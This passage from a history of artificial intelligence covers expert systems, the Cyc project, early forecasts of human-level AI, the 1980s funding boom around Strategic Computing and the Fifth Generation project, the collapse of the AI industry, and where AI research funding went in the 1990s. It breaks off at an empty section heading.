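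Expert systems often contained no statement of the limits of their knowledge, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik pointed out in *Expert Systems* (1986). A system for diagnosing infections might therefore give an answer about a patient whose illness was not an infection. McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make their rules obsolete. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik thought that these systems often succeeded because they were narrow, in which case widening a successful one could remove the reason it worked.

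Feigenbaum's group had not abandoned generality entirely. They discussed a "big switch" theory, in which a general problem solver is a large collection of specialists with a switch that selects the right one. DENDRAL was a small version of this, with specialists for several chemical families and slower general methods for everything else. The group also wrote a program that used the general theory of mass spectrometry to derive working specialist rules for amines, ethers, alcohols and two families of sulphur compounds. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a later account of the project, describes automating the acquisition of knowledge as the group's route to generality. But the rule-writing program needed a good theory to start from, like that of mass spectrometry, and most everyday subjects don't have one.

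A program might instead have learned from examples. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had learned to play much better than Samuel, but Michie considered generalising from particular cases the least understood of the abilities an intelligent system would need. Neural networks, which consist of many simple units and learn the strengths of the connections between them from data, were out of favour. Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in 1969 that simple versions had severe limits. In her widely used 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed attempts to learn from random networks in two sentences, on the ground that none had succeeded. She also called the need for knowledge one of the few firm results of AI's first 20 years.

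### Cyc

If intelligence requires knowledge, a general program might need a very large amount of it. In 1984 Douglas Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, began Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. It was based at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of American companies.

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of facts that Lenat's team entered: people have to be awake to eat; you can usually see someone's nose but not their heart; and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Books and encyclopedias rarely mention such facts because their readers already know them, so a program could not easily collect them by reading.

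Lenat also thought that programs could not learn to read without this knowledge, because they could not resolve ambiguities like the one in Winograd's example. He thought other learning required it too, because people mainly learn things close to what they already know. His solution was to write roughly a million statements by hand, after which Cyc would be able to learn much of the rest by reading. He wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had started with little chance of success but saw no alternative.

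Cyc soon needed specialised parts of its own. Most everyday statements have exceptions. For example, people can't see another person's heart, but a surgeon can during heart surgery. Lenat's team therefore divided Cyc's knowledge into hundreds of contexts, each with its own assumptions, for situations such as weddings, camping trips and business meetings. They also gave up looking for one general theory of time or cause and wrote several smaller theories that covered the common cases. They accepted that the program would miss some valid conclusions so that it could run faster and use a richer language for representing knowledge.

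The size of the Cyc project is disputed. Haigh writes that Lenat received 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. Lenat's article puts the work from 1984 to 1995 at "a person-century", or 100 years of one person's labour. That is an average of about nine people at a time, whereas 400 researchers would have done that much work in three months. MCC had about 400 staff, so Haigh's figure probably describes the whole consortium. His funding figure probably does too, since $500 million for 100 years of labour would be $5 million per person per year. In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Liu estimates that it cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years over four decades. At that rate, the first person-century would have cost about $10 million. Cyc was a long and unusual commitment to general intelligence, but it did not take anything like $500 million from other research in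 the 1980s.

Lenat expected Cyc to start learning substantially from text in the mid-1990s. The project became an independent company, Cycorp, in 1994, and MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* reports that its first substantial government contract followed in 1996. By 2017 Cyc had 24.5 million rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes its use in specific tasks, including one system that searched for suitable patients for medical studies and another that looked for insider trading. In one case it inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed that they had once sat together. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had achieved general intelligence. Decades of writing down common sense by hand were not enough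 to achieve it, though this does not prove that common sense is unnecessary.

### What researchers had expected

These difficulties were embarrassing because several of the field's founders had made bold predictions. Muehlhauser traced many of these predictions to their original sources. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind, and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997.

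Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, is that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, including those that involve rough terrain, unusual problems or dealing with others face to face. But Simon was writing about comparative advantage in the economic sense, which people can have in a job even if machines do it better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. His expectation that people would keep some jobs is therefore consistent with his forecast that machines would be able to do them all.

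In 1961 Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was more confident, and wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal.

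There is good reason to believe him. Darrach described the robot Shakey as almost ready to explore the moon, when it could barely get down a straight corridor, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place and had invented quotations. Minsky later said that in those years he had shared McCarthy's estimate of four to 400 years. But Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying this before 1981, so Minsky's memory of his earlier caution may be unreliable. Minsky did make the 1967 forecast.

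Other researchers were less confident. J. C. R. Licklider, who later directed ARPA's first large investments in AI, wrote in 1960 that it might take ten years or 500 before computers could do much thinking alone, and that they might be useful partners to human thinkers until then. Claude Shannon, who co-organised the Dartmouth workshop, thought pattern recognition and translation might require a completely different kind of computer.

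The best evidence of wider opinion is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Michie published the results in the same article as the chequerboard puzzle. Muehlhauser gives the percentages for when respondents expected computers with adult human intelligence:

| Expected arrival | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
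| After more than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. Most respondents did not share the founders' most optimistic views, though a majority expected human-level machines within 50 years. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes that Michie explained little about the poll's method. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that there also seem to have been only about five possible answers, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have chosen 50.

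### The loss of the general goal

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed the possibility of human-level AI arriving within the next few decades. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. Both men extrapolated from growth in computing power, not from progress in expert systems. The collection is incomplete, and researchers may have kept their hopes private after seeing earlier predictions fail. Still, the scarcity of predictions suggests that talking about general intelligence had become risky for a serious scientist. As early as 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott described his field as always "on the border of respectability".

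The boom of the early 1980s did not revive the goal of general intelligence. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about commercially useful expert systems. The historian Daniel Crevier recalled thinking at the time that broad AI might be many years away, but that programs which captured a specialist's decisions were within reach. Some journalists wrote about machines with genuine intelligence. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether a breakthrough was near, but was mostly about how hard it was to build even simple, narrow programs.

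Some leading researchers were unhappy with the change. In 1984, when expert systems were the dominant approach, Minsky and Roger Schank complained that these systems relied largely on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They said real advances would need new ideas. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nilsson described a major shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", highly competent in limited areas. He dated the shift to the 1970s and attributed it partly to the difficulty of building general systems.

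General-intelligence research had therefore lost much of its standing before the market for expert systems began to collapse in 1987. The collapse mainly hurt companies and projects that had already chosen narrow goals. It may have made a return to general work harder, but it cannot explain why most researchers had left that work.

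## The spending boom of the 1980s and its collapse

Funding for AI grew quickly in the early 1980s, within a decade of the British cuts and the end of DARPA's speech programme. Companies bought expert systems to save on skilled labour, and governments paid for research partly because they feared Japanese competition. Both expected useful products within a few years. By the early 1990s, AI software companies were losing money as a group, and DARPA was abandoning machine intelligence as the goal of its main computing programme.

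### Expert systems find buyers

The best-known commercial expert system was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). XCON turned each customer's requirements into a complete set of computer parts that would work together, chosen from tens of thousands. Before XCON, DEC had relied on a long process of review and testing to catch mistakes in these selections. The first version of XCON used 480 rules. According to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems reported that XCON had cut delivery times by months.

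*Putting Knowledge to Work*, an article in Time magazine, reports that DEC's expert system XCON went into use in 1981. For several years it was the only commercial expert system by which other companies could judge the technology. The article puts DEC's savings at $25 million a year. DEC claimed more than $40 million, but that figure included savings from a related system.

Other companies wanted similar savings, and AI researchers set up businesses to sell them the technology. Peter Hart had worked on SRI's robot project until DARPA's money ran out. He then became known for an expert system for geology, ran an AI laboratory for the company Schlumberger, and co-founded an expert-system company in 1983. He recalled new expert-system companies appearing at "what seemed like one a week". Edward Feigenbaum co-founded three of them. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) compares the boom to the dot-com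 bubble of the late 1990s, with unrealistic expectations and soaring conference attendance.

Many of the new systems ran on Lisp machines, which were workstations with processors designed to run Lisp efficiently. John McCarthy developed this programming language in the late 1950s for working with lists of symbols, and many AI researchers used it. Lisp programs constantly create and discard lists, so the computer has to keep reclaiming memory, which ordinary computers did slowly. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines. The machines were very expensive, but for a few years they had little competition.

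### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year programme to develop a "Fifth Generation" of computers. The name follows the custom of grouping computers into generations by their components, from vacuum tubes through transistors to increasingly dense chips. Roland and Shiman describe the project's aim as machines capable of human intelligence. Part of the project was an effort to let people use computers in ordinary language. Its goal was therefore much closer to the Dartmouth proposal's than to that of an expert system.

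The United States was ahead of Japan in nearly every branch of computing, but Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips and were challenging them in cars and electronics. Feigenbaum led a campaign to present the Fifth Generation as a major economic threat. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". As a founder of expert-system companies, he stood to gain from such a programme.

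Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in July 1981, was less alarmed. He thought Japan mainly wanted machine translation and came to believe that its project was no major threat to the United States. But Roland and Shiman report that the project gave him a strong argument for asking Congress for money.

Britain responded with the Alvey programme, and European governments set up a joint research programme, ESPRIT. Haigh links these programmes to a common belief among politicians that leadership in computing would soon matter more to a country's success than traditional manufacturing.

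American companies also organised their own response, MCC, the research consortium that later housed the Cyc project. William Norris, chairman of the computer company Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982, and MCC opened in September 1983 with 19 member companies. Members paid a fee to join and then chose which research to support from among software, computer architecture, computer-aided design and chip packaging. Haigh describes MCC as sponsored by the government, but Roland and Shiman report that many founding members were wary of government money and the supervision that came with it. Roland and Shiman put MCC's total research spending over its first eight years at $300 million, which is further reason to doubt Haigh's figure of more than $500 million for Cyc alone.

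### Kahn, Cooper and the plan for Strategic Computing

The largest American programme was DARPA's Strategic Computing. This account relies mainly on Roland and Shiman's history for who decided what inside the agency. DARPA commissioned the history and then withdrew its support, and the historians never got full access to the records. A review in Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* points out that they concentrate on individuals more than on institutions or policies. They may therefore give too much weight to the disagreement between two officials that runs through their book.

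Robert Kahn, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on the condition that the budget grow. He wanted to restore basic research, which seeks understanding. In the early 1970s it had received about 60 per cent of the office's money, and the other 40 per cent had gone to applied research, which serves a stated use. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, roughly reversed these proportions. He asked how DARPA would measure the success of each proposal and what the "mid-term exams" would be, and he complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

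In September 1982 Kahn proposed spending an extra $648 million to $730 million over six years on microelectronics, faster computers and AI. He called abilities such as understanding speech, interpreting images and planning "generic applications". Researchers would develop each ability once, and engineers could then reuse it in many "specific applications", such as an assistant for pilots. The plan kept part of the ambition of general-intelligence research because, like the General Problem Solver and EMYCIN, it separated general machinery from any particular use. Kahn expected only one or two specific applications to get far within the six years.

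Cooper, an electrical engineer who had run a NASA space centre, thought DARPA funded too many university papers and too few products. Congressional staff had also told him that a request of this size needed a clear, forceful case. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he insisted on military applications to show politicians clearly what they were paying for and to steer the computing office's research in a direction that DARPA could explain.

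Kahn accepted that the research would lead to applications, but not that anyone could name them in advance and give dates for them. He liked to compare this to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. Cooper's model was closer to the Apollo programme, in which managers set a goal and worked out the steps and deadlines that led to it. But Strategic Computing's managers were setting dates for discoveries. The National Research Council points out that their programme needed fundamental advances, whereas Apollo was mainly an engineering project based on established science.

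Cooper also paid for a study of military uses of computing by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers. Its chairman was Joshua Lederberg, who had helped start DENDRAL. Lederberg had worked in AI and had reason to think well of it, unlike the outsider whom British officials had asked to judge the field ten years earlier.

Kahn's second plan, of May 1983, met most of Cooper's demands. It described a ten-year "engineering development program" whose first phase would cost $689 million, including $130.5 million for applications. Universities would get only 25 to 30 per cent of the money, and industry most of the rest. The plan also called for Lisp machines to run ten times faster by 1986, and for logical inference machines to go from 10,000 steps a second to 100 million by 1990.

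DARPA announced Strategic Computing in 1983 as a ten-year programme costing $1 billion, with one application for each of three military services:

- For the Army, an autonomous land vehicle, which would drive itself.
- For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate", which would assist pilots in flight.
- For the Navy, a system to help manage air battles.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never resolved the disagreement between its founders. Kahn wanted to develop new technology in the laboratories and then move it into applications, while Cooper wanted the needs of applications to determine which technology was developed. The two approaches could have worked together, but in practice they sometimes conflicted.

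### What the federal figures show

The National Research Council reprints figures for federal spending on AI research that Goldstein compiled in 1992. They include Strategic Computing and are in millions of dollars:

| Year | Basic research | Applied research | Total | Basic research as share of total | DARPA's basic research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 42% | 21.6 |
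| 1985 | 63.1 | 94 | 157.1 | 40% | 34.1 |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252 | 32% | 41 |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257 | 33% | 44 |
| 1988 | 86 | 188 | 274 | 31% | 36 |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled in four years, but funding for applied research tripled, so the basic share of the total fell from 42 to 31 per cent.

The National Research Council warns that the categories of basic and applied research are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. DARPA, for example, budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied research, although the programme paid for work on speech and vision that a university might have called basic. But that decision does not explain the decline in basic research's share of funding. The share fell from 78 to 54 per cent with Strategic Computing excluded, and would have fallen from 88 to 73 per cent if the whole programme had counted as basic. The decline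 could be illusory only if agencies had also changed how they classified their other AI work.

DARPA's spending on basic research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, while its spending on applied research rose from $135.5 million to $151 million. Total federal spending on basic research held steady that year only because agencies outside the Defense Department spent $8.5 million more. In its text, the National Research Council rounds DARPA's 1988 figure for basic research up to $40 million and describes a doubling since 1984, which obscures the drop from 1987.

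The figures are also in nominal dollars, so inflation accounts for some of the growth, though prices rose far too little in these years to explain a doubling. The series ends in 1988, so it does not show whether DARPA's cut began a decline. It also has no category for general-intelligence research. Researchers trying to build a general program were more likely to get funding for basic research, but much basic research concerned a single ability, such as recognising speech.

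### The "Dark Ages" panel of 1984

Some researchers expected trouble while spending was still rising. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel by describing a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. In his worst case, which he did not think likely, Strategic Computing would collapse within five years because its vehicles did not work. The Japanese government would abandon computing, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. Some people called this an "AI Winter", by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

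Roger Schank, also of Yale, explained how it might happen. Large companies were starting AI groups, and many of the people in them had little training beyond a book on the subject. These groups would produce less than their employers expected. Company presidents would then complain to Defense Department officials above DARPA, who might lose faith in AI whether or not the technology was at fault.

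Schank was more worried about what the boom was doing to research. A DARPA representative had told him that the agency had more money for science than scientists to spend it on. DARPA could not raise university salaries, and companies were offering researchers large sums to become developers. Schank called science "the least appealing job on the market right now". He said that as he learned more about why the hard problems were hard, fewer people were working on them. He warned students against believing that a doctorate meant building another expert system.

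He did not oppose business, and had just started an educational software company himself. But he distinguished AI, which meant making machines intelligent, from its "derivatives", which were better software. He thought companies should sell derivatives as long as somebody was still doing AI. He also admitted that ten years earlier he had expected to solve within a decade problems that he now thought might take more than fifty years.

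Schank's evidence was a series of conversations, but it fits Goldstein's figures, in which applied spending grew much faster than basic spending. It also suggests that the labour market had changed quickly. When Kahn planned Strategic Computing in 1982 and 1983, he believed the tight budgets of the 1970s had left the field with more researchers than it could support. By the time of the panel, DARPA was competing for researchers with the industry it had helped to create.

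Ronald Ohlander, the panel's speaker from DARPA, expected some companies to fail but thought there would be enough important successes to keep the government interested. An audience member asked whether DARPA might drop AI as it had dropped speech understanding in the 1970s. Ohlander put the chances at "nil", and cited Cooper's enthusiasm as a reason. That enthusiasm offered little assurance, because Cooper had always planned to stay for only four years. He left in July 1985, and Kahn left two months later.

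John McDermott, XCON's designer, thought disappointed customers would learn what the technology could do and try again, provided that a reasonable share of systems proved useful. When an audience member asked him to name successes other than XCON, he listed several, but said he did not know at first hand how much their owners used them or what they saved. Another audience member worked for one of America's 50 largest companies, where a four-person AI group was already trying to stop using the term "AI", three years before the market turned. The group was managing expectations in the way Drew McDermott had imagined.

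### Lisp machines lose to cheap workstations

The market for Lisp machines was the first part of the industry to collapse, in 1987 according to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*. The National Research Council attributes this to the rapid improvement of general workstations, especially those of Sun Microsystems. Engineers of all kinds bought these workstations, so their makers could spread development costs over many more customers than a company that sold only to AI programmers. Once an ordinary workstation could run Lisp well enough, few customers had a reason to pay for a specialized one. Software companies also rewrote their expert-system shells, which are inference engines without the rules, to run on cheaper machines.

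The makers of Lisp machines would probably have failed even if expert systems had met every expectation, because their customers could run the same software on cheaper computers. DARPA's planners had not foreseen this. Roland and Shiman note that Kahn, like most computer scientists of his generation, paid little attention to the personal computer. Companies competing in the personal computer market eventually spent far more on research and development than Strategic Computing's $1 billion.

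### The cost of maintaining expert systems

Expert systems were hard to maintain, which was a problem for the companies that sold the software, even though cheaper hardware should have helped them. A system's rules had to change whenever the products or practices they described did. Haigh reports that companies that had bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it. These experts were scarce, and the boom had driven up their wages. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems.

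At DEC this was probably still a bargain. Even if each of the 59 had cost $200,000 a year, a high figure for 1989, the total would have been about $12 million, less than half of Time's estimate of what XCON alone saved. But XCON was a poor guide to what most buyers could expect. DEC sold complicated computers in large numbers, so a small improvement in each order added up to a lot of money. A company with fewer or simpler decisions to automate would have needed some of the same specialists and saved much less.

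Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas in research laboratories, and start-ups with university connections sold both in the 1980s. Database companies such as Oracle thrived. One likely reason is that a database program works the same way whatever its owner stores in it, so a vendor can maintain one product for all its customers, whereas much of an expert system's value was in rules specific to one company, which had to maintain them itself.

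The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* nevertheless found that AI vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993. It estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of the 500 largest American companies used AI to some degree. But the vendors were not profitable. Starting a business was cheap, so dozens of companies entered the market and dozens left it. Four of the larger vendors took in $473 million over those six years and lost $106 million. The assessment attributes much of the loss among the companies it surveyed to the decline of mainframe computers, for which some vendors had written their products.

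The name "artificial intelligence" also lost its commercial value. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1994 article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, recalled that the phrase had once "worked magic" with investors but had then become "poison". Companies that still used the technology learned to hide it. Some of the apparent collapse was therefore a change of label, and counting only companies and products labeled AI would exaggerate the collapse.

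### DARPA turns to high-performance computing

About 60 per cent of Strategic Computing's money went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. The National Research Council reports that contractors struggled to meet the programme's well-publicised milestones. In some cases the AI did not work well enough, and in others it worked but was hard to fit into a larger system.

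The plan was based on the belief that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were nearly ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University had criticised this belief at the 1984 panel, saying that people were looking at a few working systems and concluding that "all it takes is more of the same", with 30,000 rules or a faster machine. Lighthill had argued in 1972 that faster hardware would do little to overcome the combinatorial explosion, and researchers saw little in Strategic Computing to contradict him.

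DARPA abandoned the autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. The vehicle was one of the three applications that Cooper had used to justify the programme, and after it ended DARPA had less to show the Army and Congress. Still, Haigh credits DARPA-funded work at Carnegie Mellon with laying a foundation for later self-driving vehicles, and he reports good progress on speech recognition.

By then the officials who had made the original promises had left. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher, ran the computing office for two years after Kahn, and Jack Schwartz replaced him in November 1987. DARPA ended the vehicle within weeks of Schwartz's arrival and cut its basic AI research in his first year, but this timing does not prove that he was responsible. If Goldstein's figures are for federal budget years, which begin in October, DARPA had probably settled much of its 1988 budget before Schwartz took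 over. Pressure to cut spending had also been growing since 1985, when Congress passed a law to reduce the federal deficit. Roland and Shiman report that the law disrupted Strategic Computing.

*AI winter* states that Strategic Computing cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. In Goldstein's figures, however, the programme's contribution to federal AI funding (the difference between his totals with and without it) rose from $92 million in 1987 to $115 million in 1988. Both could be correct if DARPA refused new projects but kept paying for existing ones, in which case the effect would appear only after Goldstein's series ends.

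DARPA kept funding computers but redirected the programme towards high-performance computing (very fast machines for scientific calculation). It replaced the goal of machine intelligence with "grand challenges" such as weather prediction. Roland and Shiman, quoted by Haigh, write that DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet".

The choice also had a technical reason, which Kahn had described in his 1983 plan. Strategic Computing's faster machines were to use many processors at once, so programmers had to divide each problem among them. This is fairly easy for regular numerical work. In a weather model, for instance, each processor can do the same kind of arithmetic for a different region of the atmosphere. In a program that reasons with symbols, the next step often depends on the result of the previous one, so programmers cannot divide the work in advance.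 The new machines therefore suited scientific calculation better than AI, which DARPA had used to justify them. Steven Squires, who managed the work on parallel computers, became Strategic Computing's chief scientist and later ran the office that succeeded Kahn's. Roland and Shiman conclude that, overall, DARPA kept the strong parts of the programme and dropped the weak ones, including AI.

### Two explanations of the collapse

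*NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarises AI researcher James Hendler's explanation of the collapse, from *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (Hendler, 2008), as three conditions that came together. First, the US government had cut AI funding in the 1970s, but the effects took five to ten years to appear because existing projects ran to their end. Second, AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, although these were succeeding in industry, and turned to subjects where they had made less progress. Third, the hardware for running AI programs became much cheaper, which upset the balance of power within research.

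In Haigh's account, governments and investors inflated a bubble of hype around expert systems. It burst when customers could not maintain the systems they had bought and Strategic Computing's projects disappointed. Hendler thinks the field suffered partly because researchers did not take credit for a success, but Haigh thinks that success was much smaller than people had claimed.

The evidence for Hendler's first condition is weak, because federal funding for AI was growing rapidly in the years when he expects the earlier cuts to have taken effect. The cuts could have acted indirectly, by reducing the number of students who trained as researchers and so leaving too few to do the work of the 1980s. Schank's conversation with the DARPA representative is consistent with this explanation, but also with Schank's own view that industry had hired the researchers away.

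The other two conditions have better support. Schank, for example, was a leading researcher who distinguished AI from its derivatives and did not count expert systems as AI. Cheap hardware destroyed the market for Lisp machines. But neither condition explains why software vendors lost money while their sales were rising. Haigh's point about maintenance explains this better, because a customer who must hire scarce specialists has less to spend on software and less reason to buy more.

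Haigh overstates the collapse when he writes that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening "just as described" by Drew McDermott. Many start-ups survived, large companies kept using expert systems, and DARPA still spent $187 million on AI in 1988. Haigh himself notes that AI funding and publications rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The boom did end, but its parts failed at different times and for different reasons. The failure of Strategic Computing mattered most to general-intelligence research, because Kahn's plan for reusable abilities had been the closest thing to a general goal in DARPA's budget.

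## Where research money went in the 1990s

After Strategic Computing, DARPA cut the budget that included its basic AI research but kept funding AI for particular military uses. It is harder to establish whether total AI funding fell, because Goldstein's figures for federal AI spending end in 1988 and the later figures come from budget lines that also funded other kinds of computing. Total spending, basic research and funders' interest in general intelligence each need separate evidence, since total spending can hold steady while basic research shrinks, and basic research can grow while funders lose interest in general intelligence.

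### DARPA

The National Research Council reports that DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a drop of 37 per cent before adjusting for inflation. The budget paid for work on knowledge representation, reasoning, planning and machine learning, all of which a generally intelligent program would need. It also covered software technology, microelectronics and human-computer interaction, so the totals don't show how much of the cut, if any, fell on AI.

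A comparison with 1988, when DARPA spent $36 million on basic AI research alone, makes this unlikely. If all its basic AI money in 1996 came from the information sciences budget, it spent at most $22 million, and basic AI research would have lost well over a third of its funding in eight years. The comparison does not hold if DARPA had moved basic work into other programmes or started to classify it as applied. At least one other programme, Intelligent Integration of Information, supported some basic AI research, but the council does not give its budget.

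That programme combined data from many sources to give commanders a better picture of the battlefield. It also aimed to make retrieving information from large, changing databases 100 times faster. A larger applied programme, Intelligent Systems and Software, received roughly $60 million in 1995 to help military staff make decisions under stress and time pressure. It too covered work outside AI, such as tools for software development and factory automation. Researchers in these programmes had much less freedom than ARPA's favoured laboratories had in the 1960s.

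Universities could not easily replace DARPA's money. The National Academies estimate that federal agencies had provided about 70 per cent of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering since 1976. DARPA had long been the dominant federal sponsor of computer science.

### The National Science Foundation

The NSF, a civilian agency, did not need to show that the research it funded had a military use. Its budget line closest to AI was Information and Intelligent Systems. The Computing Research Association's *FY 1999 CISE Budget* and the NSF's *Summary of FY2002 Budget Request to Congress* give amounts for that line.

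| Budget year | Millions of dollars | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 34.63 | Actual |
| 1998 | 39.86 | Plan |
| 1999 | 46.74 | Request |
| 2000 | 41.43 | Actual |
| 2001 | 48.84 | Plan |
| 2002 | 48.02 | Request |

The two figures for actual spending show a rise of about 20 per cent in three years. The plans and requests are a poorer guide, since the NSF asked for more in 1999 than it spent in 2000. This budget line also paid for databases, digital libraries, robotics and research on computers and society, so the NSF could have spent the whole increase on digital libraries. In 1997 its computing directorate spent more than twice as much, about $77 million, on advanced computing infrastructure and related research. This fits the turn towards high-performance computing that DARPA had already made.

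The NSF also supported AI through broader programmes. In October 1997 the NSF (1997) announced 28 grants worth over $22.5 million for "Learning and Intelligent Systems", a programme on how people, animals and artificial systems learn. A psychologist and an AI researcher might share one of these grants, so it is hard to say how much of the money was for AI.

The heading "Knowledge and Distributed Intelligence" was even broader. Earlier that year, the NSF (1997) proposed to spend $58 million on it, on top of more than $355 million in existing projects that it considered related. Those existing projects were worth more than the $273 million that the entire computing directorate spent in 1997. Counting every programme with "intelligence" in its name would therefore greatly overstate the funding for AI.

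### Britain, Japan and Europe

No series comparable to these figures exists for Britain after the Alvey programme, Japan after the Fifth Generation project or the European programmes. Haigh mentions Alvey and ESPRIT but does not give their budgets. On Japan, *AI winter* records only that the Fifth Generation project's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s.

The loss of those goals matters because they had been unusually close to general intelligence, but it does not mean that Japan stopped funding AI. According to the National Research Council, seven of the 20 largest holders of AI-related US patents between 1976 and 1997 were Japanese companies. Hitachi had 192, second to IBM's 297.

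### South Korea

AI research grew in South Korea while it struggled elsewhere. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, counted Korean publications from 1981 to 2000 with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence". The number of articles generally rose, and so did the number of books, though with some sharp falls. From the late 1980s, the government and companies funded AI work by researchers who studied the brain. *The Spring of Artificial Intelligence in Its Global Winter* also argues that AI research grew in South Korea from 1987 to 1993, the years usually given for the second AI winter.

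Shin does not say how much money the researchers received, and the keywords would also pick up brain research unrelated to AI. The counts are therefore better evidence of interest than of funding.

The growth had local causes. Several computer scientists returned from the United States in 1985 and organised Korea's first AI association. Its chairman, Kim Jin-Hyung, warned members in 1986 about exaggerated reports of AI's successes. The military government was promoting computers across the country, but most Koreans could not use them without learning some English. Kim wanted computers that could read handwritten Korean instead.

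This was difficult because Hangul, the Korean alphabet, combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into characters that often look alike. Some researchers turned to neural networks. In 1994, South Korea hosted an international conference on the subject with 300 papers from 20 countries.

Kim chose to work on the narrow task of reading handwriting because it would be useful to Korean society. Some of his colleagues hoped to model the functions of the brain, but they too applied their models to recognising text. South Korea therefore escaped the slump in AI without returning to general-intelligence research. However, *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea* points out that AI had not always flourished there.

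### AI under other names

Some researchers avoided the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1990s, much as Drew McDermott had imagined in 1984. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls that she was advised not to use the term on her job applications when she received her doctorate in 1990.

Companies also changed their vocabulary. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh explains that people in the 1980s used "expert system" for almost any software that applied written rules to a complex process. In the 1990s they called the same basic idea "business logic". Such rules also became central to network security. The National Research Council adds that some users preferred "knowledge-based systems" because "expert system" implied too much ability. A 1997 review estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use, and other software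 contained many smaller ones.

Some researchers whose work now counts as AI had never been welcome in the field. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, admits that the young field had attacked and excluded neural networks, pattern recognition and even probability theory. By the 1990s these researchers had little to gain from joining. Mitchell writes that people in machine learning, who build programs that learn to make predictions from data, were often quick to distinguish their subject from AI. Haigh reports that as late as 2011, the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee and found few interested.

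Renaming can make AI funding seem to fall when it has not. Suppose an agency spends $10 million on AI in 1985 and the same amount on the same work in 1995, but half of that work is now called machine learning. If the agency counts only projects labelled AI, it will report a fall to $5 million. A historian could correct this by counting all machine learning as AI in 1995, but this would show growth that never happened if the 1985 total left out projects that were already called machine learning.

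AI funding is hard to track because similar research was not always classified as AI. DARPA classified its 1970s speech programme as AI, for example, but IBM did not think of its own speech research that way. Measuring the trend reliably would require following the same projects from year to year under whatever names they used, and the published budget totals do not allow this.

### Conferences, patents and prizes

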